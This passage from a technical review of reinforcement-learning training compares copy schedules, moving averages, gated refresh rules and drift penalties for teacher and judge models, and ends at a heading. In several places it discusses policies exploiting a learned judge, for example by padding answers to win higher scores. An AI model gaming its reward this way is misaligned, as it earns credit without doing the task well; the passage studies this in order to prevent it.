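### A copy at the wrong moment

The chemistry ranking changed when Guo and colleagues extended training to 300 steps. With copying every 50 steps, accuracy peaked at 74.4% at step 187, fell to zero by step 189 and never recovered.

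They trace the collapse to the copy at step 150. By then the student's entropy had risen to about 0.98, nearly twice its average for the run. The rise might have been temporary, but the copy carried that state into the teacher. The student later fell into repetitive text, and the next scheduled copies passed this on to the teacher too. The lack of recovery also fits how the teacher gets its information, since a student that is never right gives it no correct attempts to learn from.

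A control run supports this explanation. It used the same teacher as the copying run up to step 100, then kept that teacher frozen, and ended at 76.5% without collapsing. The copying run copied again at step 150 and failed before its next copy at step 200, so the copy at step 150 was the only difference in schedule before the failure. The comparison uses one run of each kind, but the collapse was repeatable. With copying every 50 steps, all three seeds collapsed on both chemistry and biology, between steps 120 and 230.

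The EMA with α = 0.04 did not collapse, but its accuracy peaked at 79.8% and then fell to 71.3%. Its entropy rose to 3.0, equivalent to choosing evenly among about 20 tokens at each position. A teacher frozen from the start ended at 72.5%. After 300 steps, the EMA had therefore lost its advantage over the frozen teacher, although its best checkpoint was six points better.

### Copying only after progress

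Guo and colleagues propose a rule that waits for evidence before each copy, which they call consolidation-gated teacher refresh. Every five training steps, the program checks three conditions:

1. **Isolation:** at least 30 steps have passed since the last copy.
2. **Reward:** the average reward over the last five steps is more than 0.05 above the average recorded at the last copy.
3. **Length:** the longest response in the last five steps is less than 3.2 times the average length.

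If all three conditions hold, the program copies the student into the teacher and records the current average reward as the new reference. Otherwise the teacher stays frozen.

The reward condition limits how many times the teacher can be updated. The reward here is the share of correct answers and cannot exceed 1, so from a reference of 0.5 at most nine more copies are possible. Neither an EMA nor a fixed schedule has such a limit. The condition can also end updates permanently if the training questions become harder, because the average reward may never pass the old reference even though the student is still improving.

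In the chemistry run, the rule allowed copies at steps 45, 85 and 130. The reward at the last copy was 0.844, and the student never reached the 0.894 needed for another. Accuracy still rose from 75.2% to 80.6% over the remaining 170 steps, while the teacher was frozen. The schedule again resembles one in which the judge learns early and then stays fixed. A control that froze the teacher at step 130 would show how much the timing of the earlier copies contributed.

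Removing one condition at a time gave these results on chemistry:

| Rule | Copies | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three conditions | 3 | 80.9% | 80.6% |
| Without isolation | 12 | 76.8% | 73.1% |
| Without reward | 6 | 78.1% | 0% |
| Without length | 4 | 79.2% | 77.1% |

Without the reward condition, the program copied the student during temporary drops in performance, and the run collapsed at step 218. Without the isolation condition, the reward still had to rise by more than 0.05 between copies, so most of the 12 copies probably happened while the student was improving quickly. Copying too often can apparently do harm even when the student is improving. The length condition mattered least. It blocked one copy at step 127, when the longest response was 3.41 times the average, and removing it lowered performance by 3.5 points.

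Guo and colleagues set the thresholds from the 100-step chemistry runs and kept them for three other tasks. The table gives the final accuracy after 300 steps, with the best accuracy in parentheses.

| Task | Copy every 50 steps | EMA, α = 0.04 | Copy after progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0% (74.4%) | 71.3% (79.8%) | 80.6% (80.9%) |
| Biology | 0% (56.0%) | 47.1% (56.9%) | 48.5% (57.3%) |
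| Physics | 67.0% (70.2%) | 66.0% (72.8%) | 70.3% (73.5%) |
| Using software tools | 46.7% (61.2%) | 48.1% (64.1%) | 53.6% (64.3%) |

The conditional rule ended with the highest accuracy on every task, but its best checkpoints were only 0.2 to 1.1 points better than the EMA's. Most of its advantage comes from keeping accuracy that the EMA reaches and then loses. A developer with enough labeled questions to choose the best checkpoint would therefore gain little from the rule. Even with the rule, accuracy fell nearly 9 points from its peak in biology and nearly 11 in tool use.

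Over three runs with different seeds, the conditional rule's final scores averaged 80.5% on chemistry and 48.2% on biology, with standard deviations below one point. Neither this rule nor the EMA collapsed in any run, but three runs without a collapse are still compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. Changing one threshold at a time on biology gave final scores between 46.3% and 48.5%, so the exact thresholds seem to matter little there.

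### Moving averages that help and moving averages that hurt

Several other studies from 2026 compared an EMA teacher with a frozen one, and their results disagree even at similar mixing rates. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), an EMA with α = 0.05 shortened a reasoning model's responses and lowered its performance more than a frozen teacher did. The proposed cause is a feedback loop in which the student learns to write more confidently and the teacher, once it includes that student, favors even more confidence. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports weaker general abilities at α = 0.01 and a severe collapse in both safety and general ability at α = 0.05. In *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026), copying every five steps scored 63.4% on mathematics, nearly the same as the 64.0% with a frozen teacher.

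In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), an EMA teacher did better than a frozen teacher, which was stable but learned nothing from the student's progress, and better than a teacher identical to the student, which made training diverge. *It Takes Two* (2026), a study of teaching models when to share private information, had a similar result. An update rate of 0.0001 was too slow, while 0.01 could give better final scores than 0.001 but made training less stable, so the researchers chose 0.001.

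An EMA also helped in a harder setting. Yang, Meng and Wen (2026), in *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. When the teacher used the student's current parameters, accuracy stayed near zero for much of training. The student wrote searches that looked varied but followed fixed templates and had little to do with the question. A frozen teacher and an EMA with α = 0.05 both stabilized training after an initial drop, but the EMA recovered faster and ended with higher accuracy.

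In that EMA run, the steadier teacher allowed self-distillation to raise average accuracy on seven sets of questions from 11.4% to 20.6%, but ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers reached 34.8%. None of the runs with a self-teacher lasted more than 200 steps or included periodic copying, so they don't test for the failures that appeared later in the chemistry experiments.

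The studies may disagree partly because their starting models were not equally good at the task. The goal in the safety study was to preserve behavior the model already had in widely used languages, which a moving teacher could only dilute. The search model started with few correct answers, so its teacher had more room to improve by moving. Freezing the teacher did a lot of harm in the competition mathematics experiment and less with the voting teacher in Co-rewarding, and both results fit this explanation. It is only a guess, because the studies also differ in model, loss and extra information.

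In *TRACER*, Asadollahzadeh, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify a separate weakness of EMA teachers. They fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and used a teacher to stop this student from forgetting what it had learned. The teacher's pull depends on its distance from the student, and an EMA teacher catches up as the student slows down. *TRACER* proves that the pull shrinks toward zero whenever the student's parameters converge.

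Their alternative is an average that gives extra weight to the beginning and the end of the run. A version saved after a fraction τ of the run has a weight proportional to

1 / √(τ(1 − τ))

At the end, the first tenth of the run holds about 20% of the total weight, compared with about 0.01% in an EMA with α = 0.01 after 1,000 steps. If the student moves in a straight line without turning back, the final distance between teacher and student is provably at least the starting model's weight times the total distance moved. This bound is weak because the starting model's weight is only about 1.4% in a run of 1,000 steps and shrinks in longer ones. The actual distance can be much larger, and for a student that moves at constant speed it is half the distance moved.

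On five sets of images unlike the training images, the method averaged 64.1%, compared with 62.5% for an earlier method with an EMA teacher. The two methods also use different losses, so the averaging may not account for the whole gain. However, direct measurements showed that the EMA teacher's predictions converged on the student's, while the new teacher's did not.

Copying every step could still work in mathematics because the teacher was given the solution, so it could improve the student even when both had the same parameters. The CLIP teacher has only the information the student has, so its only advantage is its older parameters. A target judge usually has no extra information either. An average that permanently includes a share of the first judge's parameters would resist corrections as well as drift, as would a penalty toward a fixed early judge, so it suits a judge that was reliable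 to begin with.

### A gate for a judge that may drift

In the chemistry experiments, a rise in reward meant more correct answers, because a program compared each answer with a known one. Guo and colleagues did not test the rule with a learned judge. A judge's reward also rises when the judge becomes more lenient, as it did in Sarr's simulation. The reward condition would then allow a copy because of the drift it was meant to block, and the inflated score would become the new reference.

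The length condition would not reliably catch this because it compares the longest response with the average, and that ratio stays the same if every response doubles in length. The isolation condition would still work, but it only delays the copy.

In self-distillation, the student that earns the reward becomes the next teacher, so the reward is direct evidence about the model being copied. With a separate judge, the policy earns the reward but the online judge is copied, so even a real improvement in the policy would not show that the new judge is better than the old one.

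Developers could instead test both judges on pairs of answers and copy the online judge to the target only if it agrees with trusted labels more often than the target does. The answers should come from the current policy because a fixed test set can miss a judge's failures on new outputs, as in Chen and Pan's image study.

This need not take many labels, because only pairs on which the judges disagree can show which is better. If the two judges disagree on 10% of 250 pairs, people have to label only about 25. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about √(0.1/250), or 2 percentage points, so an improvement of 5 points would stand out about as clearly as the reward threshold does in the chemistry runs. For that improvement, the online judge would have to be right on about 19 of the 25. Checking as often as in the chemistry run would mean about 40 checks after the isolation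 periods and some 1,000 labels in total. The checks would not detect errors that both judges share, but copying would not make those errors worse.

Tasks with checkable answers, which already help to train the judge in Kimi K2, could be used to test whether a judge prefers correct solutions to incorrect ones, without human labels. But a judge can get better at grading mathematics while getting worse at grading essays, so this test is most useful when the checkable tasks resemble the ones the judge will score. A panel of judges from other model families could test the judge on essays directly, but the panel might share the online judge's biases and fail to detect its drift.

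## Penalizing a judge for departing from its earlier versions

A rule for when to copy controls what reaches the target judge, but it doesn't limit how far the online judge drifts during training. A penalty restrains that training directly. In the simplest case it has the same effect as an EMA, but it can also treat changes that alter the judge's verdicts differently from changes that don't.

### What to measure

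The simplest penalty is the squared distance between the judge's parameters, φ, and those of the earlier version, b:

(λ/2) × the sum of (φᵢ − bᵢ)²

where λ is the penalty's strength. Suppose a judge computes its score as

score = u × relevance + v × number of words

with relevance between 0 and 1. Raising u by 0.5 changes a score by at most 0.5 and adds 0.25 to the squared distance. Raising v by 0.01 adds only 0.0001, but it raises the score of a 300-word answer by 3. The more harmful change therefore costs 2,500 times less.

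Elastic weight consolidation corrects for this by giving each parameter its own weight. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) multiplies each squared change by Fᵢ, an estimate of how important the parameter was on earlier tasks. If we take Fᵢ to be the squared effect of a parameter on the score of a fully relevant 300-word answer, it is 1 for u and 90,000 for v. The weighted distances are then 0.25 and 9, which correctly ranks the changes by their effect on that score. This method treats each parameter separately, so it can miss when changes to different parameters reinforce or cancel each other.

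Another approach compares scores instead of parameters. Developers keep a fixed set of outputs with the earlier judge's scores and penalize

(λ/2) × the mean of (new score − old score)²

Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization*, use this form in Q-learning. They argue that it is better to regularize a network's outputs than its parameters, because the outputs depend on the parameters in a complex way. This form also takes little memory for a judge that gives numerical scores, because each old score is a single number and the old judge doesn't have to be kept.

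The weakness of this penalty is that it discourages changes that make no difference. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) notes that a reward model is determined only up to an added constant. Adding 5 to every score therefore doesn't change the preferences the model predicts or, under group relative policy optimization, what the policy learns. The table shows three changes to a judge that initially scored two answers 2 and 1.

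| New scores | Ranking | Mean squared change in scores | Squared change in the gap | KL divergence of preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 6 | Same | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 2 | Same | 2.5 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 1.4 and 1.6 | Reversed | 0.36 | 1.44 | 0.16 |

A penalty based on raw scores is about 70 times as large for the harmless shift as for the reversal. Comparing the gaps between scores, or subtracting each prompt's average score first, removes this problem.

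The last column uses the preference probabilities. If the old judge prefers the first answer with probability p and the new one with probability q, the divergence is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This measure also ignores added constants, and it penalizes changes only lightly where the judge was already confident. If a score gap grows from 6 to 9, the divergence is only 0.005, although the squared change is 9. Such a small penalty is reasonable if the policy learns from preferences, but a policy that trains on raw scores would get a much stronger push toward the winning answer.

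A judge that writes out its reasoning needs a penalty on text, usually the KL divergence of the new judge from the old one. Suppose the old judge wrote "clear" or "lucid" equally often before the same verdict, and the new one writes "clear" 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.37, compared with 0.17 for the reversed preference in the table, measured in the same direction. The penalty does limit changes in the verdicts, because their divergence can never exceed that of the whole text, but much of the penalty may come from changes in writing style.

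The choice of outputs on which the penalty is measured matters as much as the formula. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) finds that vision-language models trained on a series of tasks forget earlier ones despite a KL penalty. It attributes this to measuring the penalty on the current task's data, while the harmful changes affect earlier tasks. A judge could fail in the same way. If the policy now writes only long answers, a penalty measured on those answers does not directly prevent changes in how the judge ranks short ones. A fixed set of outputs should therefore include kinds that the policy has stopped producing.

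### Which version to stay close to

Since a penalty toward the first judge limits distance and one toward the previous version limits only speed, developers may want to use both. In the earlier quadratic example with curvature h, let λ₁ be the strength of the pull toward the first judge, b₀, and λ₂ the strength of the pull toward the previous judge, b. Each update then gives

x = (hφ + λ₁b₀ + λ₂b) / (h + λ₁ + λ₂)

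Once the judge has settled, x equals b, so λ₂ cancels out and the judge stops at (hφ + λ₁b₀)/(h + λ₁). With h = 1, λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 24, this point is halfway between the first judge and the values that best fit the new data, and the judge covers half the distance to it in about nine updates.

An EMA can also serve as the reference. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, compare a fixed reference, a moving average and periodic copying in direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on labeled pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The policy itself acts as an implicit one, whose score for an answer is

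β × log(policy's probability / reference model's probability)

Here β is a constant, often 0.05 in the experiments. Suppose training has made the difference between the two answers' log probabilities 40 larger than it is under the reference. The implicit score gap is then 0.05 × 40 = 2, and the factor that scales further training on this pair is 0.12. Copying the policy into the reference resets the gap to zero and raises the factor to 0.5, which lets the policy keep moving away from its starting point.

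After training on a fixed preference dataset with a fixed reference, Llama-3-8B won 18.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test that corrects for answer length. It won 27.3% when the reference was an EMA with α = 0.8, and 27.7% when the reference was replaced with a copy of the model every 32 steps. These two references lagged the model by an average of 0.25 and 15.5 steps, so the exact age mattered little here. But on two other tasks, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with an EMA at α = 0.6 lost more comparisons against ordinary DPO than it won.

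In a smaller model, the methods with moving references also gave better answers than the fixed reference at the same high KL divergence from the starting model. Distance from the starting model was therefore not harmful in itself. But the preference labels did not change during training, so the model's errors could not affect later labels. A judge that learns from its own verdicts lacks this protection, and a moving reference could let it drift. *ADPO* (2025) also favors a moving reference for small networks that learn online from noisy preferences, and suggests a fixed one for learning from a stable teacher.

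### How strong to make it

A fixed weight is hard to choose because how strongly the data pushes the model to change varies during training, so the same λ may be too weak at first and too strong later. Developers can instead set a limit on how much the model may change and let the program adjust λ. *COPR* (2024) adjusted a penalty in a similar way to keep language models from forgetting old preferences.

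Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SIFR*, use a budget to train image generators. After each round, the program measures the drift D, the mean squared difference between the model's outputs and those of a reference model, and smooths it over past rounds. It then updates the multiplier by

log λ ← log λ + s × (D/budget − 1)

where s is a step size. The program limits the term in parentheses to between −1 and 1 and also keeps λ within set bounds. If s is 0.1, drift at twice the budget raises λ by about 10.5% per round, and drift at half the budget lowers it by about 5%.

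On a 9-billion-parameter generator, the adjusted multiplier led to a higher reward after 500 rounds than any of five fixed weights between 0.01 and 0.5. In another experiment, the model collapsed with or without the penalty when the researchers trained it only on above-average images, without also training it away from below-average ones.

SIFR regularizes the policy, while the reward models that score the images stay fixed. Its reference is an EMA with a mixing rate of 0.5, so the budget limits how fast the policy moves more than how far it moves in total. A model moving steadily in one direction would be two rounds' movement from this reference when the program measures the drift. After 2,000 rounds, it could be 1,000 times as far from its starting point as the budget lets it drift from the reference. Liao and colleagues mention a frozen reference with its own budget as an option, but don't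 use one by default.

A judge's KL budget is easier to interpret than a penalty weight. An average KL divergence of 0.01 lets a 50% preference move to about 57%. But an average can hide a few large changes. With 100 pairs, the judge could use the entire budget on one of them and move its preference from 73% to 12%. If that pair represents the kind of answer the policy is starting to exploit, developers could miss the problem by looking only at the average, so they should also monitor the largest changes.

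### Replacing the target network with a penalty

Piché and colleagues compared a penalty on outputs directly with a target network. They show that the gradient with a target network equals the ordinary Q-learning gradient plus a term that depends on the distance between the new and old parameters. This term looks like a penalty but can have the wrong sign. In the earlier two-state example with estimates of w for state A and −2w for state B, the gradient is

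w + 2γw̄ = (w + 2γw) − 2γ(w − w̄)

The first parenthesized term is the ordinary gradient. The remaining term is subtracted, so it pushes w away from its old value, w̄. This is why a long refresh period made that example diverge. The strength of the term also depends on γ, which is fixed by the problem.

Their alternative computes targets with the newest parameters and adds an explicit penalty on changes in the estimates. In the same example, with λ = 1 and a long refresh period, each refresh multiplies w by 0.26, compared with −1.8 for the target network. Like the earlier penalty, it doesn't stop the original example, where B's estimate is 2w, from diverging.

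They then tested both methods on a small maze where they could calculate the true values. The methods did about equally well when the agent learned mostly from its own best actions, but the penalty did much better when at least half of the agent's actions were random. Refreshing the target network less often reduced errors at first, but eventually slowed learning too much. The penalty let the researchers set its strength separately from the refresh period.

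In six Atari games, replacing DQN's target network with the penalty raised scores by 6% to 42%, averaged over ten seeds. With Double DQN, a later version, the penalty gave higher scores in four games and lower scores in two. With Rainbow, which combines several further improvements, scores were higher in two games, about the same in three and lower in one. The researchers tuned the strength of the penalty but kept the target networks' existing settings, so part of the gain may come from tuning. As in the other Q-learning comparisons, the benefit was smaller in methods with more ways of stabilizing training.

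### Penalties on reward models and written judges

In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) tried to preserve what a language model had learned before it became a judge. They kept the model's original output layer alongside the new scoring layer and trained both on the same internal features. The loss was a weighted sum of the usual preference loss and a text-generation loss, so the features had to remain useful for writing.

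The best version of this method trained the output layer to produce the preferred answers. With 40,000 training pairs, it raised a 2-billion-parameter judge's accuracy from 68.8% to 71.5% on familiar data and from 70.3% to 78.7% on HHH-Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Another version, which compared the model with the original, reached only 71.6% on HHH-Alignment, so preserving a general skill worked better here than explicitly measuring the distance from an earlier model.

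The regularized judges also worked better for training policies. The gold reward kept rising with them, whereas it soon began to fall with ordinary judges. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) more directly penalizes the distance between a reward model's internal features and those of a frozen pretrained copy. Both studies train the judge before it gives rewards, so their results concern its accuracy on new outputs, not drift during policy training.

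*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) has the clearest test of penalty strength on a judge that writes. Its judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes criteria and a critique before scoring answers. Reinforcement learning rewards the judge when its scores agree with known preferences, and a KL penalty discourages it from departing from a reference model. Liu, Wang and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08, and 0.08 was the most stable. When the weight was too small, the judge tended to collapse on some kinds of prompts, such as ordinary chat, and favored others.

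This happened even though the labels came from outside, so a judge trained on correct labels can still lose skills that its training data don't protect. With the penalty, the reinforcement learning stage still raised the judge's average on four benchmarks from 68.8 to 69.9. The best penalty weight was the largest one tested, so an even stronger penalty might have worked better. Training also relied on the penalty to keep the judge's output in the right format, which could account for some of its benefit.

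Penalizing the policy does not replace penalizing the judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against a fixed judge with four KL penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. These policies all exploited the judge in similar ways, as did the policy trained with no penalty.

*HPSv3++* (2026) continues to train an existing image reward model on preferences about newer generators' images. It uses orthogonal gradient descent, which removes the part of each update that would, to a first approximation, change the model's predictions on old data. The model learned the new preferences while keeping its accuracy on the old ones. This is close to what a judge needs between rounds of policy training, but here too the new labels came from outside the training loop.

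### A judge that changes with its policy

Few experiments test such a penalty on a judge that changes along with the policy. The closest is *CREAM* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2024), which trains language models that rank their own answers. In each round, the model writes five answers to every prompt and ranks them by the same kind of implicit score that DPO uses. It then learns to prefer its top-ranked answer to its bottom-ranked one.

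CREAM has the current and previous versions of the model rank the same answers and counts how many pairs they order the same way. If they agree on eight of the ten pairs, the consistency rate is 80%. CREAM averages this rate over all prompts and trains the model toward that degree of preference instead of complete certainty. Disagreement between the versions makes the next update weaker, which also slows a judge that is changing quickly, but CREAM does not penalize the judge for the disagreement itself.

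The researchers compared this with unregularized training and with a simple KL-style penalty for diverging from a reference model. The table gives average accuracy on five reasoning and knowledge tests.

| Method | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-ranking | 80.2% | 49.4% |
| No penalty, after two rounds | 80.7% | 40.1% |
| Simple penalty, after two rounds | 81.8% | 48.1% |
| Fixed consistency rate, after two rounds | 81.3% | 50.0% |
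| CREAM, after two rounds | 83.4% | 50.5% |

Llama-2, the weaker model, lost nine points without a penalty, and the simple penalty prevented most of that loss. With Llama-3, the unregularized model fell to 68.6% after five rounds, while CREAM peaked at 83.7% after three and ended at 82.7%.

The experiment shows that restraining a self-judging model can prevent a large loss of real performance. But the judge and the policy are the same model, so the method slows both, and the benefit could come from slowing either one. The judge also changed only between rounds, and the published table gives a single result for each method. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates a separate reward model with feedback from the policy's outputs and anchors it to the average score of the starting policy's answers to each prompt. That average records the general level of the judge's scores but not how it ranks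 the answers.

The evidence for penalizing a separate judge while a policy trains against it is mostly indirect, because it comes from value estimates in games, from policies, and from judges that learned from outside labels before they gave any reward. A direct test would train the same policy against a continually updated judge, vary only the judge's penalty, and measure the gold reward.

### Preserving the old judge's mistakes

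The main objection to these penalties is that they preserve an earlier judge's errors as firmly as its correct verdicts. Suppose the old judge preferred a plain answer to a padded one with a probability of only 27%, and new labels favor the plain answer 90% of the time. If the judge can fit this pair freely, the KL penalty from the table gives a new preference of

(0.90 + 0.27λ) / (1 + λ)

At λ = 1 the judge prefers the plain answer with a probability of 58%. At λ = 3 the probability is 43%, so the policy still gets a higher reward for padding. Any λ above about 1.7 preserves the wrong ranking. Too much restraint can also greatly reduce the judge's accuracy. When Yang and colleagues froze all of the judge's original features and trained only a new scoring layer, its accuracy on familiar data was 63.8%, compared with 72.1% for ordinary training.

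One remedy is to update the reference. If λ is 3 and each update uses the previous judge as its reference, the preference for the plain answer passes 50% on the second update and continues toward 90%. But a persistent error in the new labels would change the judge just as quickly. Moving the reference only after a test against trusted labels would help distinguish a real improvement from such an error.

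More new labels can also overcome a fixed penalty. In the formula, the penalty acts like extra labels copied from the old judge. A penalty equivalent to 100 such labels would preserve the wrong ranking against 50 new labels but not against 60. Collecting more labels helps only if developers keep the total strength of the penalty constant. If they average the loss over all new labels and leave λ unchanged, the penalty grows with the dataset and the extra labels make no difference.

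Developers can also choose which outputs the penalty covers. An old judge is usually most reliable on outputs like those in its training data and least reliable on the new kinds that the policy has learned to write. A penalty measured only on familiar outputs would still let training correct the judge's scores for extreme padding. This correction requires a flexible enough judge. A judge with a single coefficient for length, for example, can't both reward moderate length and punish excessive length. If the original human labels are still available, training on them again protects old skills better than the penalty does, because the labels don't contain the old judge's errors.

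None of these choices reveals an error that the old and new judges share. In CREAM, the rankings of successive versions of Llama-3 eventually agreed on 92% of pairs, yet the model's ranking accuracy was at most about 70%. Wang and colleagues also measured agreement with an outside reward model instead of the previous version. After one round, this raised the average for Llama-2, whose own earlier judgments were less reliable, from 48.8% to 50.2%, but left Llama-3's almost unchanged, at 81.6% compared with 81.7%.

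## What is lost when the judge falls behind the policy

Slowing a judge delays good changes along with bad ones. Some delay is routine, because the policy keeps writing new kinds of answers and the target judge is late in learning to score them. A rarer delay occurs when developers find a fault and correct the online judge, because the target judge keeps rewarding the fault for a while. Several studies have measured the harm from routine delay, mostly by comparing a judge that keeps learning with one that doesn't. Developers can calculate the harm from a late repair using the averaging formula.

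### How soon a judge goes out of date

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older language models and tested them on answers from newer ones. The four older models solved 17% to 26% of a set of hard mathematics problems on a single try, while the five newer models solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the right one.

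The paper defines *future-proofing* as a judge's accuracy on newer answers minus its accuracy on older ones, when it was trained on older answers. *Backward compatibility* is the accuracy of a judge trained on newer answers minus that of a judge trained on older ones, with both scoring older answers. The *refresh advantage* compares the same two judges on newer answers. The table averages each measure over nine combinations of three base models and three training methods.

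| Measure | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Future-proofing | −3.6 points | −6.2 to −0.9 |
| Refresh advantage | +4.1 points | +0.3 to +7.6 |
| Backward compatibility | −1.1 points | −3.3 to +2.1 |

Future-proofing measures how much worse a judge does on newer answers, but part of that drop may occur because a newer model's mistakes are harder for any judge to spot. One judge based on Llama-3.1-8B lost 4.1 points on newer answers, and training on newer answers recovered only 0.3 of them. That recovery, called the refresh advantage, is a better measure of what an outdated judge loses because it compares the old and retrained judges on the same answers.

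An online judge continues from its previous state at each update, so the more relevant test is whether an old judge catches up if it trains further on newer answers. Singh and colleagues tried this with direct preference optimization. They conclude that the further-trained judge nearly matched a fresh one for two of the three models, but their own measurements suggest otherwise. With Ministral-8B, the old judge was 1.6 points less accurate on newer answers than on older ones. The further-trained judge was 1.1 points less accurate than the old judge on older answers and lost another 0.4 points on newer ones, leaving it 1.5 points below the old judge's accuracy on older answers. Further training therefore gained only about 0.1 points on newer answers, while a fresh judge gained 4.3.

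The same arithmetic gives gains of 3.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.7 for Mistral-24B, compared with 7.0 and 4.4 for fresh judges. The paper presents matching figures as the remaining advantage of a fresh judge, so it probably mislabels them. If so, a judge that continues from its old parameters can stay out of date even when it trains on current answers, and a faster average would not help.

The difference between these two generations of models is also much larger than the change in a policy over a typical lag. If a policy made the same progress in 1,000 steps, and the judge's loss of accuracy grew in proportion to its lag, a lag of 24 steps would reduce accuracy by about 0.1 points and a lag of 99 steps by about 0.4. The loss could be larger in reinforcement learning, because training pushes a policy toward answers that its judge overrates, and none of the models in the study had trained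 against the judges.

Unfamiliar questions lowered accuracy more than newer models did. Judges were on average 4.9 points less accurate on questions that were not in their training data than on new answers to familiar questions. A judge that keeps up with the policy's style can therefore still fall behind if the prompts change.

### Updating the judge from the policy's progress

Better accuracy on test pairs matters only if it leads to a better policy. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* tests this with a policy and a judge of 8 billion parameters each. The method works as follows:

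1. The policy writes five answers to each prompt, the judge scores them, and the policy trains on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers.
2. The program keeps the checkpoint whose answers the judge most often prefers to the previous policy's. If the judge prefers them less than 60% of the time, training stops.
3. The old and new policies answer another set of prompts. The program labels the new policy's answer as the better one in each pair.
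4. The program discards pairs in which the judge scores the new answer far below the old one. It trains a new judge on the remaining pairs and on pairs that the original judge labeled.
5. The policy trains again, now with the new judge.

Every new judge starts from the original reward model, which keeps small errors from building up in its parameters. The filter and the older labels add some protection. The judge's training objective does not penalize departures from an earlier version.

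The weak point is the assumption that the newer answer is better. If the policy has mainly learned to pad its answers, training on these labels will make the next judge reward length even more. The filter would keep these pairs because the current judge gives padded answers high scores.

In the Mutual-Taught experiment, the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for answer length, rose from 23.1% to 38.4% after one policy update and 54.1% after two. A policy trained with a fixed judge reached 47.2% after three updates. The new judge can't account for all of that lead, because Mutual-Taught was already ahead by 38.4% to 33.6% after one update, when both methods had used only the original judge.

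Two other results isolate the judge's effect better. When the researchers retrained the judge only on the original judge's labels, the policy scored 6.3 points lower, losing most of its lead over the policy trained with the fixed judge. They also trained a different policy, Mistral-7B, with each version of the judge. It won 42.0% of comparisons when trained with the original judge, 45.5% with the first update and 46.8% with the second. Only the judge differed between these runs, so the updated judges seem to have provided a better reward.

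Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, ran a similar loop for ten iterations. They added a Challenger model that learns to write tasks on which the policy scores poorly. In each iteration, the Challenger trains for 5 steps and the policy for 15 while the judge stays fixed. The judge then trains for 8 steps, starting from its latest parameters. The table shows the final average scores of a policy with 4 billion parameters, which started at 44.9 on tasks with checkable answers and 9.6 on open-ended tasks.

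| Judge | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, frozen | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| 8 billion parameters, updated | 54.4 | 20.8 |
| 3 billion parameters, frozen | 52.1 | 19.6 |
| 3 billion parameters, updated | 52.6 | 22.3 |

Freezing the larger judge made little difference for three iterations. After that, the policy trained with the frozen judge stopped improving, while the policy trained with the updated judge improved through the tenth iteration. Two earlier self-training methods, one based on majority votes and the other without a judge, peaked after two iterations. Freezing the judge lowered scores by 0.6 to 1.7 points on checkable tasks and by 2.8 to 4.4 points on open-ended ones. The loss on checkable tasks was similar to the loss from freezing the voting teacher in Co-rewarding.

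Chu and colleagues argue that the policy plateaus when a fixed judge can no longer tell its good answers from its bad ones. If so, a policy trained with a smaller frozen judge should normally plateau at a lower level, but the policy trained with the smaller one did better on open-ended tasks. The plateau could also come from the policy exploiting a particular judge's biases. How much J-Zero helps also depends on the policy. Ordinary training had already made Llama-3.2-3B a capable assistant, and J-Zero raised its overall score by only 1.1 points.

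### Labels based on how an answer was made

J-Zero trains its judge on labels that do not depend on the judge's scores, rather than averaging or penalizing the judge's parameters. In half of the training pairs, J-Zero labels the policy's answer as better than the Challenger's, because only the policy trains to answer tasks. In the other half, the Challenger splits a task into three to five parts, the policy solves each one, and the Challenger combines the results. J-Zero labels this combined answer as better than the policy's direct answer.

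Chu and colleagues checked the labels with Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model. It agreed with 87.9% of the policy-over-Challenger labels in the first iteration and about 66% later, as the tasks became too hard for both models. Only 21.1% of the labels based on splitting tasks were right at first, because splitting initially made the answers worse. That share passed 50% in the fourth iteration and later reached 70% to 80%.

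Since the program uses equal numbers of both kinds, only about 55% of all labels were right in the first iteration, barely better than chance. The wrong labels probably didn't ruin the judge because it learned so little at a time. Each iteration had eight updates of 64 pairs, or about 500 pairs in total, and the judge's learning rate was half the policy's. It took 80 small steps over the whole run, so it learned slowly even without a moving average.

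The judge's accuracy on RM-Bench, a separate test of reward models, rose from 92.6% to 94.0%. It improved most on pairs in which the better answer is written more plainly than the worse one, from 85.1% to 89.9%, so the judge did not become more easily swayed by style.

The labels can still drift. If a judge rewarded padding, the policy's answers would become longer than the Challenger's, and the next judge would learn from the labels to prefer length. The RM-Bench result suggests that this effect was weak over ten iterations, but it could be stronger in a longer run or with a judge that starts out less accurate.

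### Changing the criteria instead of the judge

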